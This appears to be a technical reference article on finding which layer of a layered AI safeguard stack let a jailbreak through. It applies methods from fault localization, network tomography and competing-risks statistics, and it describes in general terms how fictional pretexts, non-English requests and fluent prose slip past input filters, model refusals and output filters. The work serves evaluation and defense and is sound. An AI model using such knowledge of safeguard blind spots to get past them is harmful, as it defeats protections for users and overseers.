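# Finding Which Safeguard Failed in a Black-Box AI System

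## Layered safeguards, jailbreaks and what an outside tester sees

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, some of which is dangerous, including fraud manuals, malware and directions for making weapons. Developers therefore add safeguards, the parts of an AI system meant to stop harmful output. One kind is the guardrail, which *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu et al., 2024) defines as an algorithm that takes in a model's input or output and determines whether to act on it, for instance by blocking it. Another is training the model itself to refuse. Most products combine several safeguards. When safeguards act one after another, each is called a layer, and the layers, in the order a request meets them, form the safeguard stack.

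Layered safeguards fail when someone words a request in a way that gets past every layer and the system returns harmful text. An outside tester can see that the system failed but can't tell from the text which layer was at fault. Software engineers face a similar problem when they have to find which part of a program caused a wrong result, and two of their methods might also work here.

Fault localization ranks the parts of a program by how likely each is to have caused an observed failure. It usually does this by comparing which parts ran in failing tests with which ran in passing ones. The number used to rank each part is called its suspiciousness score.

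Mutation testing checks how well a set of tests finds faults. An engineer makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on all of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants whose test results differ from the original program's. A low score means the tests are not adequate for finding faults of that kind.

### One request, three layers

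A layered system can have an input filter, a model with refusal training and an output filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this arrangement as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the user's prompt and LLM is the model. The input filter classifies the prompt. If the prompt passes, the model writes a response, which may be a refusal, and the output filter classifies that response before the user gets it.

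Real systems can have more than three layers of safeguards. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes six stages at which a developer can intervene, including rewriting the prompt and revising the finished answer. But three layers are enough to show why it is hard to tell which safeguard failed. A harmful request sent to a three-layer system can end in five ways.

| Ending | Input filter | Model | Output filter | What the tester sees |
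|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked on the way in | Blocks | Does not run | Does not run | A refusal |
| Refused by the model | Passes | Refuses | Passes the refusal | A refusal |
| Blocked on the way out | Passes | Writes harmful text | Blocks | A refusal |
| Harmless answer | Passes | Writes harmless text | Passes | A harmless answer |
| Successful attack | Passes | Writes harmful text | Passes | The harmful text |

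A jailbreak attempt can also end in a harmless answer, an outcome people tend to overlook. Sometimes the model fails to understand the disguised request, and no safeguard has acted. A safeguard can also be the cause. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) describes output safeguards that make the model try again until it produces something acceptable, so the tester receives a harmless answer with no trace of the rejected draft.

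This ambiguity has already affected a large benchmark. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available models. Three gave unsafe responses less often to disguised requests than to the same requests stated plainly. These models may have recognized the disguise or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the automated scoring may have misclassified their replies. The benchmark's results do not distinguish these explanations.

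### Refusals that look alike

Three of the five endings give the tester a refusal, and the wording often does not show which safeguard produced it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists a check on the user's input and another on the model's output. When either check blocks, the system returns the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that," unless a developer has changed it.

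Amazon's cloud service works in a similar way. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, a customer sets the messages that replace blocked prompts and blocked responses, and the set-up screen described in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* has an option to use the same message for both. Amazon charges for running the model when the guardrail blocks the response but not when it blocks the prompt, so the bill separates the two cases, but it goes to the account owner rather than the tester.

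The same canned sentence returned word for word hints at a filter but doesn't show which one, and a model can also produce the same short sentence on its own.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a small language model with a filter on its input and another on its output. Both filters use Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. The system was tested on 720 prompts that two public test collections label as unsafe. According to the builders' log for the version with both filters, the input filter blocked 661 prompts, the model refused 12, the output filter blocked 7 responses, and 40 prompts got an answer. If every refusal used the same message, an outside tester would count 680 refusals and 40 answers but could not tell how many refusals came from each filter or from the model.

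The log can make the model seem to refuse less often than it would without filters. It shows the model refusing 12 of 720 prompts, but the same model with no filters refused 193 of them. The input filter had blocked the other 181 before they reached the model. This is masking, where one safeguard hides the behavior of another because it blocks first or because it blocks the same attacks.

### The terms of a jailbreak test

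A jailbreak is a request worded so that a system gives harmful output its developer wants it to refuse. Testers collect many attempts into an attack set and run them all against the system. The system is a black box to an outside tester, who sees only requests and responses. According to Maple and colleagues, the tester cannot see the model's internal numbers, its training data, the developer's hidden instructions to it, or the workings of any safety classifier.

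The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response is harmful. Xin and colleagues treat the judge as a function that takes the response and the harmful goal and returns 1 if the response meets the goal and 0 if it does not. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the prompt passes the input filter, the response passes the output filter, and the judge returns 1.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that obtain harmful output. Maple and colleagues point out that some researchers count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, some require a real attempt at an answer, and some count only answers that fulfil the harmful purpose. These definitions can produce considerably different rates. When one of the Jev researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to prompts labelled unsafe, 6 contained nothing harmful.

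An ASR also means little without its counting rule, including the number of tries allowed. Luo and Han count a harmful goal as reached if any of a fixed number of tries succeeds. Under that rule, undisguised requests reached 58 percent of the goals on Vicuna, an older open model, with five tries per goal, and 98 percent with eighty.

A judge can be wrong, and the only way to find out is to compare its verdicts with ground truth, the labels a study accepts as correct. In the MLCommons benchmark, nine human reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88. A single reviewer then labelled the rest of the 859 responses. Measured against human labels, the automated judge missed 16.4 percent of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. A tester who relies on a flag may therefore look for a faulty layer when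 no safeguard failed.

Assigning a failure to a layer requires a different kind of ground truth, a record of what each layer did with each request. Cognetti and Krishnamachari had this record because they built the system.

A tester who has no such record can try a targeted attack, which is designed to get past one safeguard without affecting the others. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju based a test of commercial chatbots on this idea. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) includes an example that shows its appeal, though the paper uses the example for a different purpose. Some filters look for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as strings of random characters. An attacker can get past one of these filters by writing fluent prose, but this doesn't help against a classifier that evaluates the meaning of the text.

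But Alotaibi and Ahmed also warn against reading too much into such attacks. A tester who defeats each of two safeguards with a prompt made specially for it still doesn't know whether any single prompt would defeat both, or how well an attacker would do against the full stack of safeguards.

### Three meanings of "which safeguard failed"

The question "which safeguard failed?" can mean three things: which layers let the attack through, which layer the design assigned to stop it, or which single repair would have stopped it. The answers can be very different, as an invented case shows.

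Suppose a company has specified what each layer of its three-layer stack must do. The input filter must block requests that state a harmful aim openly. The model must refuse harmful requests in every language the product supports, whatever the pretext. The output filter must block dangerous instructions in English, the only language its classifier handles. An attacker uses a fictional pretext to ask for dangerous instructions in Portuguese. The input filter lets the request through, the model writes the instructions, and the output filter lets them through.

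All three layers let the jailbreak through. This is true of any successful jailbreak in a strict sequence, where every request and every response must pass every layer, so knowing it adds no information.

Not every stack is a strict sequence. The Jev system sent a response to its output filter only when the input filter had given the prompt a middling score. The published counts imply that 29 of the 40 answers to unsafe-labelled prompts went through the output filter and the other 11 never reached it. The failure in those 11 cases was probably in the rule that let them skip the output filter, rather than in the filter itself.

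According to the company's document, the model was the layer responsible, because both filters did what the document asks of them. This answer depends entirely on the design, which outsiders rarely have and which may be vague even inside the company. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no clear division between a model's responsibilities and those of its guardrails.

*Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), which proposes checking the prompt and response together, observes that hostile intent often shows in the prompt, while usable harm shows in the response. A designer might conclude that the input filter should be responsible for catching visible intent and the output filter for catching visible harm. By that standard, the output filter failed in the invented case, because the intent was hidden and the response openly gave the instructions, though in Portuguese. Under a different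 design, the same events would be a different layer's fault.

Suppose the company's engineers want to know which single repair would have stopped the attack. They try three changes, one at a time, and replay the attack after each. When they make the input filter stricter, the request still passes. When they train the model further on fictional pretexts, it refuses many similar requests but still answers this one. When they extend the output filter to Portuguese, it blocks the response. Only the third change would have stopped the attack, even though the output filter had met its specification.

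"Repair" has to mean a specific change that someone could make. If it could also mean making a layer perfect, the answer would again be all three, because a perfect version of any layer would have stopped the attack. There may be several specific changes that would have stopped it, or none.

Engineers often use an easier method called ablation, in which they switch off one part and measure what changes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari worked out from their records that without the output filter, their system would have answered 47 of the unsafe-labelled prompts instead of 40. This difference measures what the current filter contributes, but not what a better filter would catch.

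### What depends on the answer

A developer has to decide which layer to repair, because tightening the wrong one turns away more legitimate users and may leave the flaw unfixed. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari put a single input filter in front of their model, answers to unsafe-labelled prompts fell from 527 to 17, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. The version with two filters refused only 10 of the safe prompts but let 40 of the unsafe-labelled ones through.

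In the invented case, the company could follow its design document and pay for more refusal training, but the attack would still work. It could instead rely on the repair that worked, which stops this attack but leaves the model short of its own specification, with one filter to catch what the model fails to refuse. I would not call either choice obviously wrong, but the company should know which one it is making.

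An evaluator has to work out what a test result shows about each part of a system. Cognetti and Krishnamachari's two-filter system answered 5.6 percent of the prompts labelled unsafe, but the model inside it answered 73.2 percent on its own. An evaluator who attributed the system's low rate to the model would badly underestimate how often the model would answer such prompts if another company ran it without the filters.

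The reverse mistake is just as easy to make, because a strong model can make a useless filter look effective. To avoid both mistakes, an evaluator would want a separate catch rate for each layer. Such a rate is identifiable if unlimited observations of the kind available would determine a single value for it. A tally of refusals and harmful answers is not generally enough to make these rates identifiable.

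## What attack results alone can determine

Suppose a tester has run an attack set against a three-layer system and knows only the ASR. A simple way to relate the ASR to the layers is to give each layer a pass rate, the share of the attack set that it would let through. The pass rates of the input filter, the model and the output filter are p₁, p₂ and p₃. The model passes an attack when it writes harmful text, so refusing the request and failing to understand it both count as blocks.

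A jailbreak succeeds only if every layer passes it. If the layers are independent, so that what one layer does with an attack gives no hint of what another would do, the ASR is the product of the pass rates:

ASR = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

This product is the usual argument for layering. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through a case in which a model refuses 60 percent of attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70 percent and an output filter catches 50 percent. No layer is very good, but together they let only 6 percent through (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5). The rates are illustrative, and the calculation runs from the layers to the ASR. A tester has to go the other way. (The examples and derivations below that carry no author's name are original to this reference.)

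### One ASR, many possible stacks

A stack with pass rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has an ASR of 10 percent, and so does a stack with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. In the first, every layer blocks some attacks. In the second, the input filter does most of the blocking and the output filter blocks nothing. Unlimited testing would establish the ASR but could not distinguish these two stacks from each other or from infinitely many others. For any two pass rates whose product is at least 0.1, some third rate gives an ASR of 10 percent.

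The ASR doesn't show which layer to repair either. Halving any one layer's pass rate lowers the ASR to 5 percent in either stack. So "the weakest layer" means nothing until someone defines weakness, and reasonable definitions give different answers. Here is the stack with the useless output filter under three different changes, each made to one layer at a time.

| Layer | Pass rate | ASR if the pass rate halves | ASR if the pass rate drops 10 points | ASR if the layer passes everything |
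|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 20% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Model | 50% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| Output filter | 100% | 5% | 9% | 10% |

The output filter is the weakest layer if weakness means a high pass rate, or if it means that removing the layer would make little difference. But cutting the pass rate by ten percentage points helps most at the input filter, which is already the strongest layer, because ten points are a larger fraction of a small rate. However, lowering a useless filter's pass rate from 100 percent to 90 is probably much easier than lowering a good one's from 20 to 10.

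### Layers that fail together

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose two layers each pass half of the attack set. The ASR is 50 percent if they pass the same half, and zero if each passes only the attacks that the other blocks. Every value in between is possible, but assuming independence fixes the ASR at 25 percent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation for two layers that see the same input:

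ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. For two layers that each pass half of the attacks, the formula reduces to 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which rises from 0 to 0.5 as ρ goes from −1 to 1. The tester now has three unknowns (two pass rates and a correlation) but only one measurement.

For other pass rates, the ASR cannot be higher than the lowest pass rate, because a successful attack must also get past that layer. With three layers, it also cannot be lower than p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2 when that number is positive. A stack with pass rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 could therefore have any ASR from 0 to 40 percent.

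Layers can fail together simply because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of strong and weak attacks, and each of two layers passes 90 percent of the strong ones and 10 percent of the weak ones. Suppose also that the layers are independent within each group. Each layer then passes 50 percent of the whole set, but the ASR is 41 percent (the average of 81 and 1), higher than the 25 percent it would be if the layers were independent across the whole set.

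Layers can also share a defect. Darapaneni and colleagues give the examples of safeguards built from the same model family, and of input and output classifiers that both fail to parse Telugu written in another script. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested real safeguards and found that failures overlapped, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others.

*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defense for government chatbots, multiplies the estimated bypass rates of four layers, then warns that three of them rely on the meaning of the text and may miss the same attacks. To correct for this, it moves the combined estimate from the product of these rates toward the worst layer's bypass rate as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. For two layers that each let through half of attacks, this gives an attack success rate (ASR) between 25 and 50 percent. The correction leaves out ASRs below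 25 percent, which occur when each layer tends to catch what the other misses. Leaving them out is prudent when designing a defense, but a tester working backwards from an ASR can't rule them out.

With three layers, every attack belongs to one of eight groups, according to which layers would pass it and which would block it. When the model refuses, there is no harmful text for the output filter to check, so the filter's entry stands for what it would have done with the text a more compliant model would have written. The eight shares add up to 100 percent, so a full description needs seven numbers. The tester sees only the share of attacks that all three layers pass, because attacks in the other seven groups all look like failed attacks.

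If the ASR is 10 percent, every layer must let through at least 10 percent of the attack set, because each successful attack got past all of them. The three layers together block the other 90 percent, so at least one must be able to block 30 percent or more, but the ASR doesn't show which one.

### What targeted attacks add

A tester can learn more by changing the attacks and watching how the ASR changes. Suppose the tester takes a baseline attack set and rewrites every attempt with a technique aimed at particular layers. Under the product model, logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

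log ASR = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃

*Network Tomography Based on Additive Metrics* (Ni and Tatikonda, 2008) uses the same step for computer networks, where a packet arrives only if every link on its path carries it. The step is useful for a safeguard stack because the unchanged layers cancel out in a comparison. If a technique doubles the input filter's pass rate and doesn't change the other layers' rates, the ASR doubles, whatever those other rates are.

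The tester then needs a table showing which attacks affect which layers. In this invented example, 1 means the attack affects the layer and 0 means it does not.

| Attack | Input filter | Model | Output filter | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | 2% |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

Attack A doubles the ASR, so it must double the input filter's pass rate. Attack B multiplies the ASR by six. The input filter accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of three for the model. Attack C multiplies the ASR by 4.5. Dividing by the model's factor of three leaves a factor of 1.5 for the output filter.

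Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes in the logarithms of the three pass rates. Each attack gives one equation, in which the change in log ASR equals the sum of the d's for the layers marked 1 in that attack's row. These equations determine every d if and only if the table has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The tester therefore needs at least as many attacks as layers, and every layer needs at least one attack that targets it.

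Having enough attacks doesn't guarantee full rank. If every attack affected either both the model and the output filter or neither, their columns would be identical, and the tester could recover only the combined effect on both layers. *A Network Coding Approach to Loss Tomography* (2010) describes the same problem in networks, where two links can't be distinguished if their success rates appear only as a product.

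#### What the table has to get right

The calculation assumes that each attack affects only the layers marked in its row, which is hard to guarantee. Rewording a request to get it past an input filter may also make it harder for the model to interpret. If the new wording doubles the filter's pass rate but halves the model's, the ASR doesn't change, and the tester wrongly concludes that the attack had no effect on the filter. If any attack could affect any layer by any amount, three attacks would give only three equations for nine unknown effects.

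The calculation also assumes that effects add on the log scale. For example, a technique that triples the model's pass rate has to triple it in every attack that uses the technique. This is impossible when the pass rate is already above a third, because tripling it would give more than 100 percent. Every ASR must also be above zero, since zero has no logarithm.

A tester can partly check these assumptions by running more attacks than there are layers. Six attacks on three layers give six equations for three unknowns. If no solution fits all six closely, something in the table or the model is wrong. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because the equations would still fit if a technique had the same unnoticed side effect every time it was used.

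If the layers are not independent, a single comparison shows only that attack A doubled the input filter's pass rate among the attempts that the other two layers would pass. An attack that affects the model changes which attempts those are, so the input filter's factor of two may not apply to attack B.

#### Why the starting pass rates stay unknown

Even with a perfect table, the tester learns how much each pass rate changed but not its starting value. The invented results fit a stack with starting pass rates of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4 and one with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 equally well, because doubling one layer's rates throughout and halving another's leaves every measured ASR the same. The output filter has the highest pass rate in the first stack but is tied with the model for the lowest in the second.

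*Network Tomography* (2007) reaches a similar limit for delays instead of pass rates. With full column rank, an engineer can recover the pattern of delays on each link, but only up to a shift, so a fixed amount of delay could belong to one link or another.

The results narrow the range of possible starting pass rates for each layer. If attack A doubled the input filter's pass rate, that rate was at most 50 percent before the attack. By the same reasoning, the model's was at most 33 percent and the output filter's at most 67 percent. Because the three rates multiply to 2 percent, each also has a minimum: 9 percent for the input filter, 6 percent for the model and 12 percent for the output filter. These ranges are wide and overlap, so they can't be used to rank the layers.

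To get exact values, the tester needs an anchor, such as an attack known to get past the input filter every time. If attack A always got past it, the filter's starting pass rate would be exactly 50 percent. Anchors for two of the layers would also determine the third layer's values. But an outside tester who sees only final answers will rarely know that an attack always gets past a particular filter.

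### Several attacks on the same goal

An ASR also leaves out which attempts succeeded, information that network engineers find very useful. In the method of Ni and Tatikonda, a source sends each packet over a shared link, and the network then copies it onto two branches, each leading to a receiver. Suppose the shared link delivers 80 percent of packets and the branches deliver 50 and 90 percent. The receivers then get 40 and 72 percent of the packets, and 36 percent reach both. From these three figures alone, an engineer can calculate the shared link's delivery rate as 0.40 × 0.72 / 0.36 = 0.8.

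The method needs the fork, and Ni and Tatikonda treat a chain of links without one as a single logical link. A strict safeguard stack is such a chain. A tester can come closest to creating a fork by trying several different attacks on the same harmful goal and recording which combination of them works.

Educational testing uses cognitive diagnosis models for this kind of data. They infer a student's hidden skills from right and wrong answers, using a table called the Q-matrix that lists the skills each question requires. In a basic version called DINA, a student needs all the listed skills to answer a question correctly, except that students who have them all sometimes slip and students missing one or more sometimes guess correctly.

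Gu and Xu (2017) prove in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* that the answers determine all the error rates and the share of students with each combination of skills if and only if the Q-matrix meets three conditions. Each skill must have a question that requires only that skill. Each skill must be required by at least three questions. After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining questions.

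Gu and Xu illustrate the failure with a test of ten questions and two skills. Two questions test one skill each and the other eight require both, so the two skills have the same pattern across those eight. Using simulated answers from 200 students, they obtained different sets of estimates that fitted equally well. The same thing happened with 100,000 students. One set of estimates put the chance of guessing the first question at 0.20, the correct value, and another put it at 0.32, but both fitted the answers equally well. More students would not have helped, because the problem was the choice of questions.

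The theory can also be applied to safeguards, although this application is original to this reference. Harmful goals replace students, types of attack replace questions, and a layer's blindness to a goal replaces a hidden skill. An attack usually succeeds when every layer it depends on is blind to the goal. The eight combinations of skills then become eight combinations of blind and alert layers, each with a share of the goals. If the conditions hold, the tester can recover all eight shares and see how far the layers fail together, which no list of ASRs would show.

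These conditions are hard to meet, though. The equivalent of a single-skill question is an attack that only one layer could stop, so the tester needs attacks already known to get past all the other layers, which is the anchor problem again. The model also requires each layer's ability to recognize a given goal to stay the same from one attack to the next. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, since a disguise works by making a layer miss a goal it would otherwise recognize.

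A tester who doesn't trust the table could also try to learn it from the results. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows when this is possible under DINA, and for three skills it takes at least six questions. But the three weaknesses found this way would be unlabeled, so the tester couldn't tell from the results which one belonged to the input filter.

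### Knowing which layer blocked first

Even if the system revealed which layer blocked each failed attack, through a log or a distinct refusal message, this would not fully determine how well each layer works on its own. In a two-layer system, for example, the input filter might block 60 of 100 attacks, the model might refuse 20 of the remaining 40, and 20 might succeed. The filter's pass rate is then 40 percent. But the model on its own could refuse anywhere from 20 of the original 100 attacks, if it would refuse none of the 60 that the filter blocked, to 80, if it would refuse all of them.

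Statisticians call this kind of masking the problem of competing risks. An animal exposed to several fatal diseases dies of only one, and a researcher wants to know how long it would have lived if another had been the only danger. *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) distinguishes crude probabilities, which researchers can observe, from net probabilities, which are hypothetical. A crude probability is the chance that an animal survives to a given age and later dies of a particular disease. A net probability is the chance that it would survive to that age if that disease were the only possible cause of death.

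Tsiatis proved that for any set of crude probabilities, there is a model with independent diseases that reproduces them exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the diseases are independent, though researchers had sometimes taken it as reassurance. Estimates that assume independence can be badly wrong. In Tsiatis's example of two dependent diseases, one choice of constants gives a true net survival of 37 percent at age 10 for the first disease, but a researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14 percent.

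In a safeguard stack, the order of the layers takes the place of time. The model in the two-layer log refused half of the attacks that reached it, so if the layers are independent, it would refuse half of all attacks. The assumption of independence fits this log perfectly, but it would fit any other log just as well, so the fit isn't evidence that the layers are independent.

In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's system, the model refused 20 percent of the unsafe-labelled prompts that got past the input filter, and 27 percent of the whole set when it ran without filters. Assuming independence would have given a fairly good estimate, but finding that out required the separate run without filters. The log alone was compatible with any refusal rate for the whole set from 2 to 93 percent.

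Such data can often provide only limits like these. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* restates Tsiatis's result for a machine that can fail in two ways, and credits Peterson with the tightest possible limits on each failure time taken separately.

Extra information can make the hidden quantities identifiable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which explanatory variables do this in two common families of survival models. Targeted attacks might help in a similar way with safeguards, since they also affect the layers by different amounts. But the theorem concerns survival times, and a tester would still have to justify comparable assumptions about what each attack does to each layer.

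A log of first blocks is also limited to attacks that failed. No layer blocks a successful jailbreak, so the log contains nothing about it.

### Explaining a single jailbreak

Engineers diagnosing a machine often start from one wrong output, as a tester starts from a successful jailbreak. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) sets out the logic of such cases. The engineer describes how each component behaves when it works, then adds what actually happened. If the description contradicts what happened, at least one component must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components that removes the contradiction when the engineer assumes they are faulty and the rest work. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would also remove the contradiction.

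Several diagnoses may fit the same observation. Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the circuit produces two wrong outputs. A fault in one of the gates could explain both errors, and so could faults in either of two pairs of gates. The observation doesn't favor any of the three explanations.

Reiter finds diagnoses from conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working, given what happened. A diagnosis contains at least one member of every conflict set and no unnecessary components. For the jailbreak imagined earlier, in which a fictional pretext in Portuguese got past all three layers, the result depends on what the design requires.

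| What the design requires | Conflict sets | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer blocks every harmful request | Input filter; model; output filter (three separate sets) | All three layers are faulty |
| The layers between them block every harmful request | Input filter, model and output filter (one set) | Any one layer is faulty |
| The input filter blocks openly stated aims, the model refuses in every supported language, and the output filter handles English | Model | The model is faulty |

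The attack and the harmful answer are the same in every row, so an outside tester has to guess the design, and the diagnosis is no better than that guess. Preferring minimal sets doesn't make up for not knowing the design. Reiter adopts that preference as a principle of parsimony, and under the second design two layers might easily be faulty at once.

Engineers usually choose between diagnoses by taking more measurements, for instance by testing a wire inside the circuit. Whether more observation could ever settle the question depends on how the system is built, a property called diagnosability. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) defines it for systems that produce sequences of events, some visible to an observer and some hidden. A type of hidden failure is diagnosable if, within a limited number of events after it occurs, an observer can always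 be certain from the visible events that it has occurred.

A broken safeguard can go unnoticed indefinitely in a layered system. Suppose an input filter and an output filter both recognize a forbidden topic, and the model would answer questions about it. If the input filter breaks, the output filter still blocks the answers, and an outsider sees no change if both filters use the same refusal message. If each filter has its own message, the outsider can detect the break at the next request on that topic. But separate messages don't reveal a broken output filter, because the input filter still blocks those requests first. To find that fault, a tester needs a request that gets past the input filter and produces an answer that a working output filter would block.

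Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, observe that designers often don't consider whether a system's faults can be diagnosed, and propose designing its controls and its diagnosis together. For a safeguard stack, this could mean giving each layer its own refusal code and adding a test mode in which chosen requests skip the input filter, which only the developer can do.

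## How software fault localization works and what it needs to see

Reiter's method of diagnosis needs a description of how each component should behave. Engineers debugging a program rarely have anything that precise, so the most studied automated methods use statistics instead. These methods need a set of tests, their results and a record of which parts of the program each test ran. A jailbreak tester has the tests and results but not the record.

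### Counting which parts ran

In spectrum-based fault localization, an engineer runs every test, notes whether it passed or failed, and uses a tool to record its coverage, which is the set of program parts it ran. A part can be anything from a line to a whole file. A formula then gives each part a suspiciousness score based on how many failing tests and how many passing tests ran it. Parts that run mostly in failing tests get high scores.

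Suppose that F tests failed and G tests passed, and that f of the failing tests and g of the passing tests ran a particular part. Two of the best-known formulas are:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + g/G)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + g))

*Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) works through a 13-line program that should return the middle of three numbers. Line 7 is faulty because it picks the second number instead of the first. Five of the six tests pass, and the sixth, with inputs 2, 1 and 3, returns 1 instead of 2. Line 7 ran in the failing test and in one passing test, with inputs 3, 3 and 5, where the mistake made no difference. Line 7's Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 1/5), or 0.83, the highest in the program. Line 1 runs in every test and scores 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. With the Ochiai formula, line 7 scores 0.71 and line 1 scores 0.41.

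A cruder method would rule out every line that ran in a passing test, including line 7. Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009), in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, explain that faulty code often runs without causing a failure, but a failure always involves a fault. They therefore preferred the Ochiai formula, borrowed from molecular biology, which depends more on failing tests than on passing ones. On 162 faulty versions of eight C programs, it consistently did better than the other formulas they tested. On average, an engineer following its ranking could skip more than 80 percent of the code.

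### Why the last layer always scores highest

To use these formulas on a safeguard stack, a tester can treat each layer as a part and each attack as a test. A blocked attack is then a passing test, and a successful attack is a failing one. A layer has run if the attack got past all the layers before it. (An output filter may also scan the model's refusals, but the counts below leave those scans out because they involve no harmful text.)

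Suppose a tester sends 100 attacks. The input filter blocks 60, the model refuses 20, the output filter blocks 10, and 10 succeed.

| Layer | Attacks that reached it | Successful (f) | Blocked here or later (g) | Share it let through | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 100 | 10 | 90 | 40% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Model | 40 | 10 | 30 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Output filter | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.90 |

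The model and the output filter each miss half of the attacks that reach them, but the output filter scores higher with both formulas only because it comes later. Every successful attack runs through all three layers, so f is 10 for each. An attack that one layer blocks doesn't reach the layers after it, so g can never rise from one layer to the next. When f stays the same, a smaller g gives a higher score.

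Even a very good output filter would still rank as the most suspicious layer. Suppose the input filter and the model block only 5 attacks each, and the output filter blocks 80 of the 90 that reach it. The Ochiai scores are then 0.316 for the input filter, 0.324 for the model and 0.333 for the output filter. A completely broken input filter that blocked nothing would look safe because it would tie with the model for the lowest score.

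Something similar can happen in an ordinary program. *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction* (Callaghan and Fischer, 2023) gives an example in which Tarantula, Ochiai and a third formula, DStar, all rank the wrong line first. That line ran in only three tests, all of which failed, but it ran only because a faulty condition three lines earlier sent the program there. An output filter is in the same position, since attacks reach it only after the earlier layers have let them through.

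Changing what counts as running doesn't solve the problem. If a layer counts as running only when it lets an attack through, the Ochiai scores become 0.50, 0.71 and 1.00, and the output filter still ranks first. It would score 1.00 in any strict stack, because every attack it lets through succeeds.

A developer could also run all three layers on every attack, even those an earlier layer has already blocked. Suppose the input filter would let through 40 of the 100 attacks, the model 50 and the output filter 60. The Ochiai scores are then 0.50, 0.45 and 0.41. A layer's position no longer affects its score, but the strictest layer now looks the most suspicious. Every successful attack gets through all three layers, so the layer that lets through the fewest other attacks best predicts success. With a log this complete, the developer could ignore the scores and compare the layers' pass rates directly.

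Each layer's pass rate can be worked out from the original scores. The square of a layer's Ochiai score is the share of attacks reaching that layer that eventually succeed, which is 10, 25 and 50 percent in the example. Dividing 10 by 25 gives the input filter's pass rate of 40 percent, and dividing 25 by 50 gives the model's pass rate of 50 percent. But the log of first blocks already gives these rates, so the formula adds no information. The rates are also subject to the masking described earlier.

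An outside tester can't even calculate most of the scores. The tester knows that 10 attacks succeeded and 90 failed, that the successful ones passed through every layer, and that all 100 reached the input filter. This is enough to score the input filter, but it would get the same scores in any stack with a 10 percent ASR. The tester can't score the model or the output filter without a log showing how many of the 90 failed attacks reached each one. The tester does know how the layers would rank, but could have known that before running any attacks.

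### Parts that no test separates

Two parts that run in exactly the same tests get the same score under any formula. Engineers call a set of such parts an ambiguity group. *FDG* (An and Yoo, 2021) gives an example of a program with five parts and three tests. Two parts ran in both failing tests and not in the passing one, so both have an Ochiai score of 1.00, although only one is faulty. A further test that runs the faulty part without the other would break the tie, but one that runs both or neither would not.

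An and Yoo developed a measure for choosing which test to add next. It favors tests that run suspicious parts and tests that split suspicious groups. In one experiment, they used 349 bugs from *Defects4J*, a standard collection of real bugs in Java programs. They started with only the failing tests, an average of 2.3 per bug, and used a tool to generate more. Someone has to judge whether the program behaves correctly in each new test, and the researchers simulated these judgments by running the tests on the repaired program. After they added ten tests, the faulty method (a named block of code) ranked first for 58 bugs, up from 5, and in the top ten for 147, up from 63. The approach remained fairly reliable when up to 30 percent of the simulated judgments were wrong.

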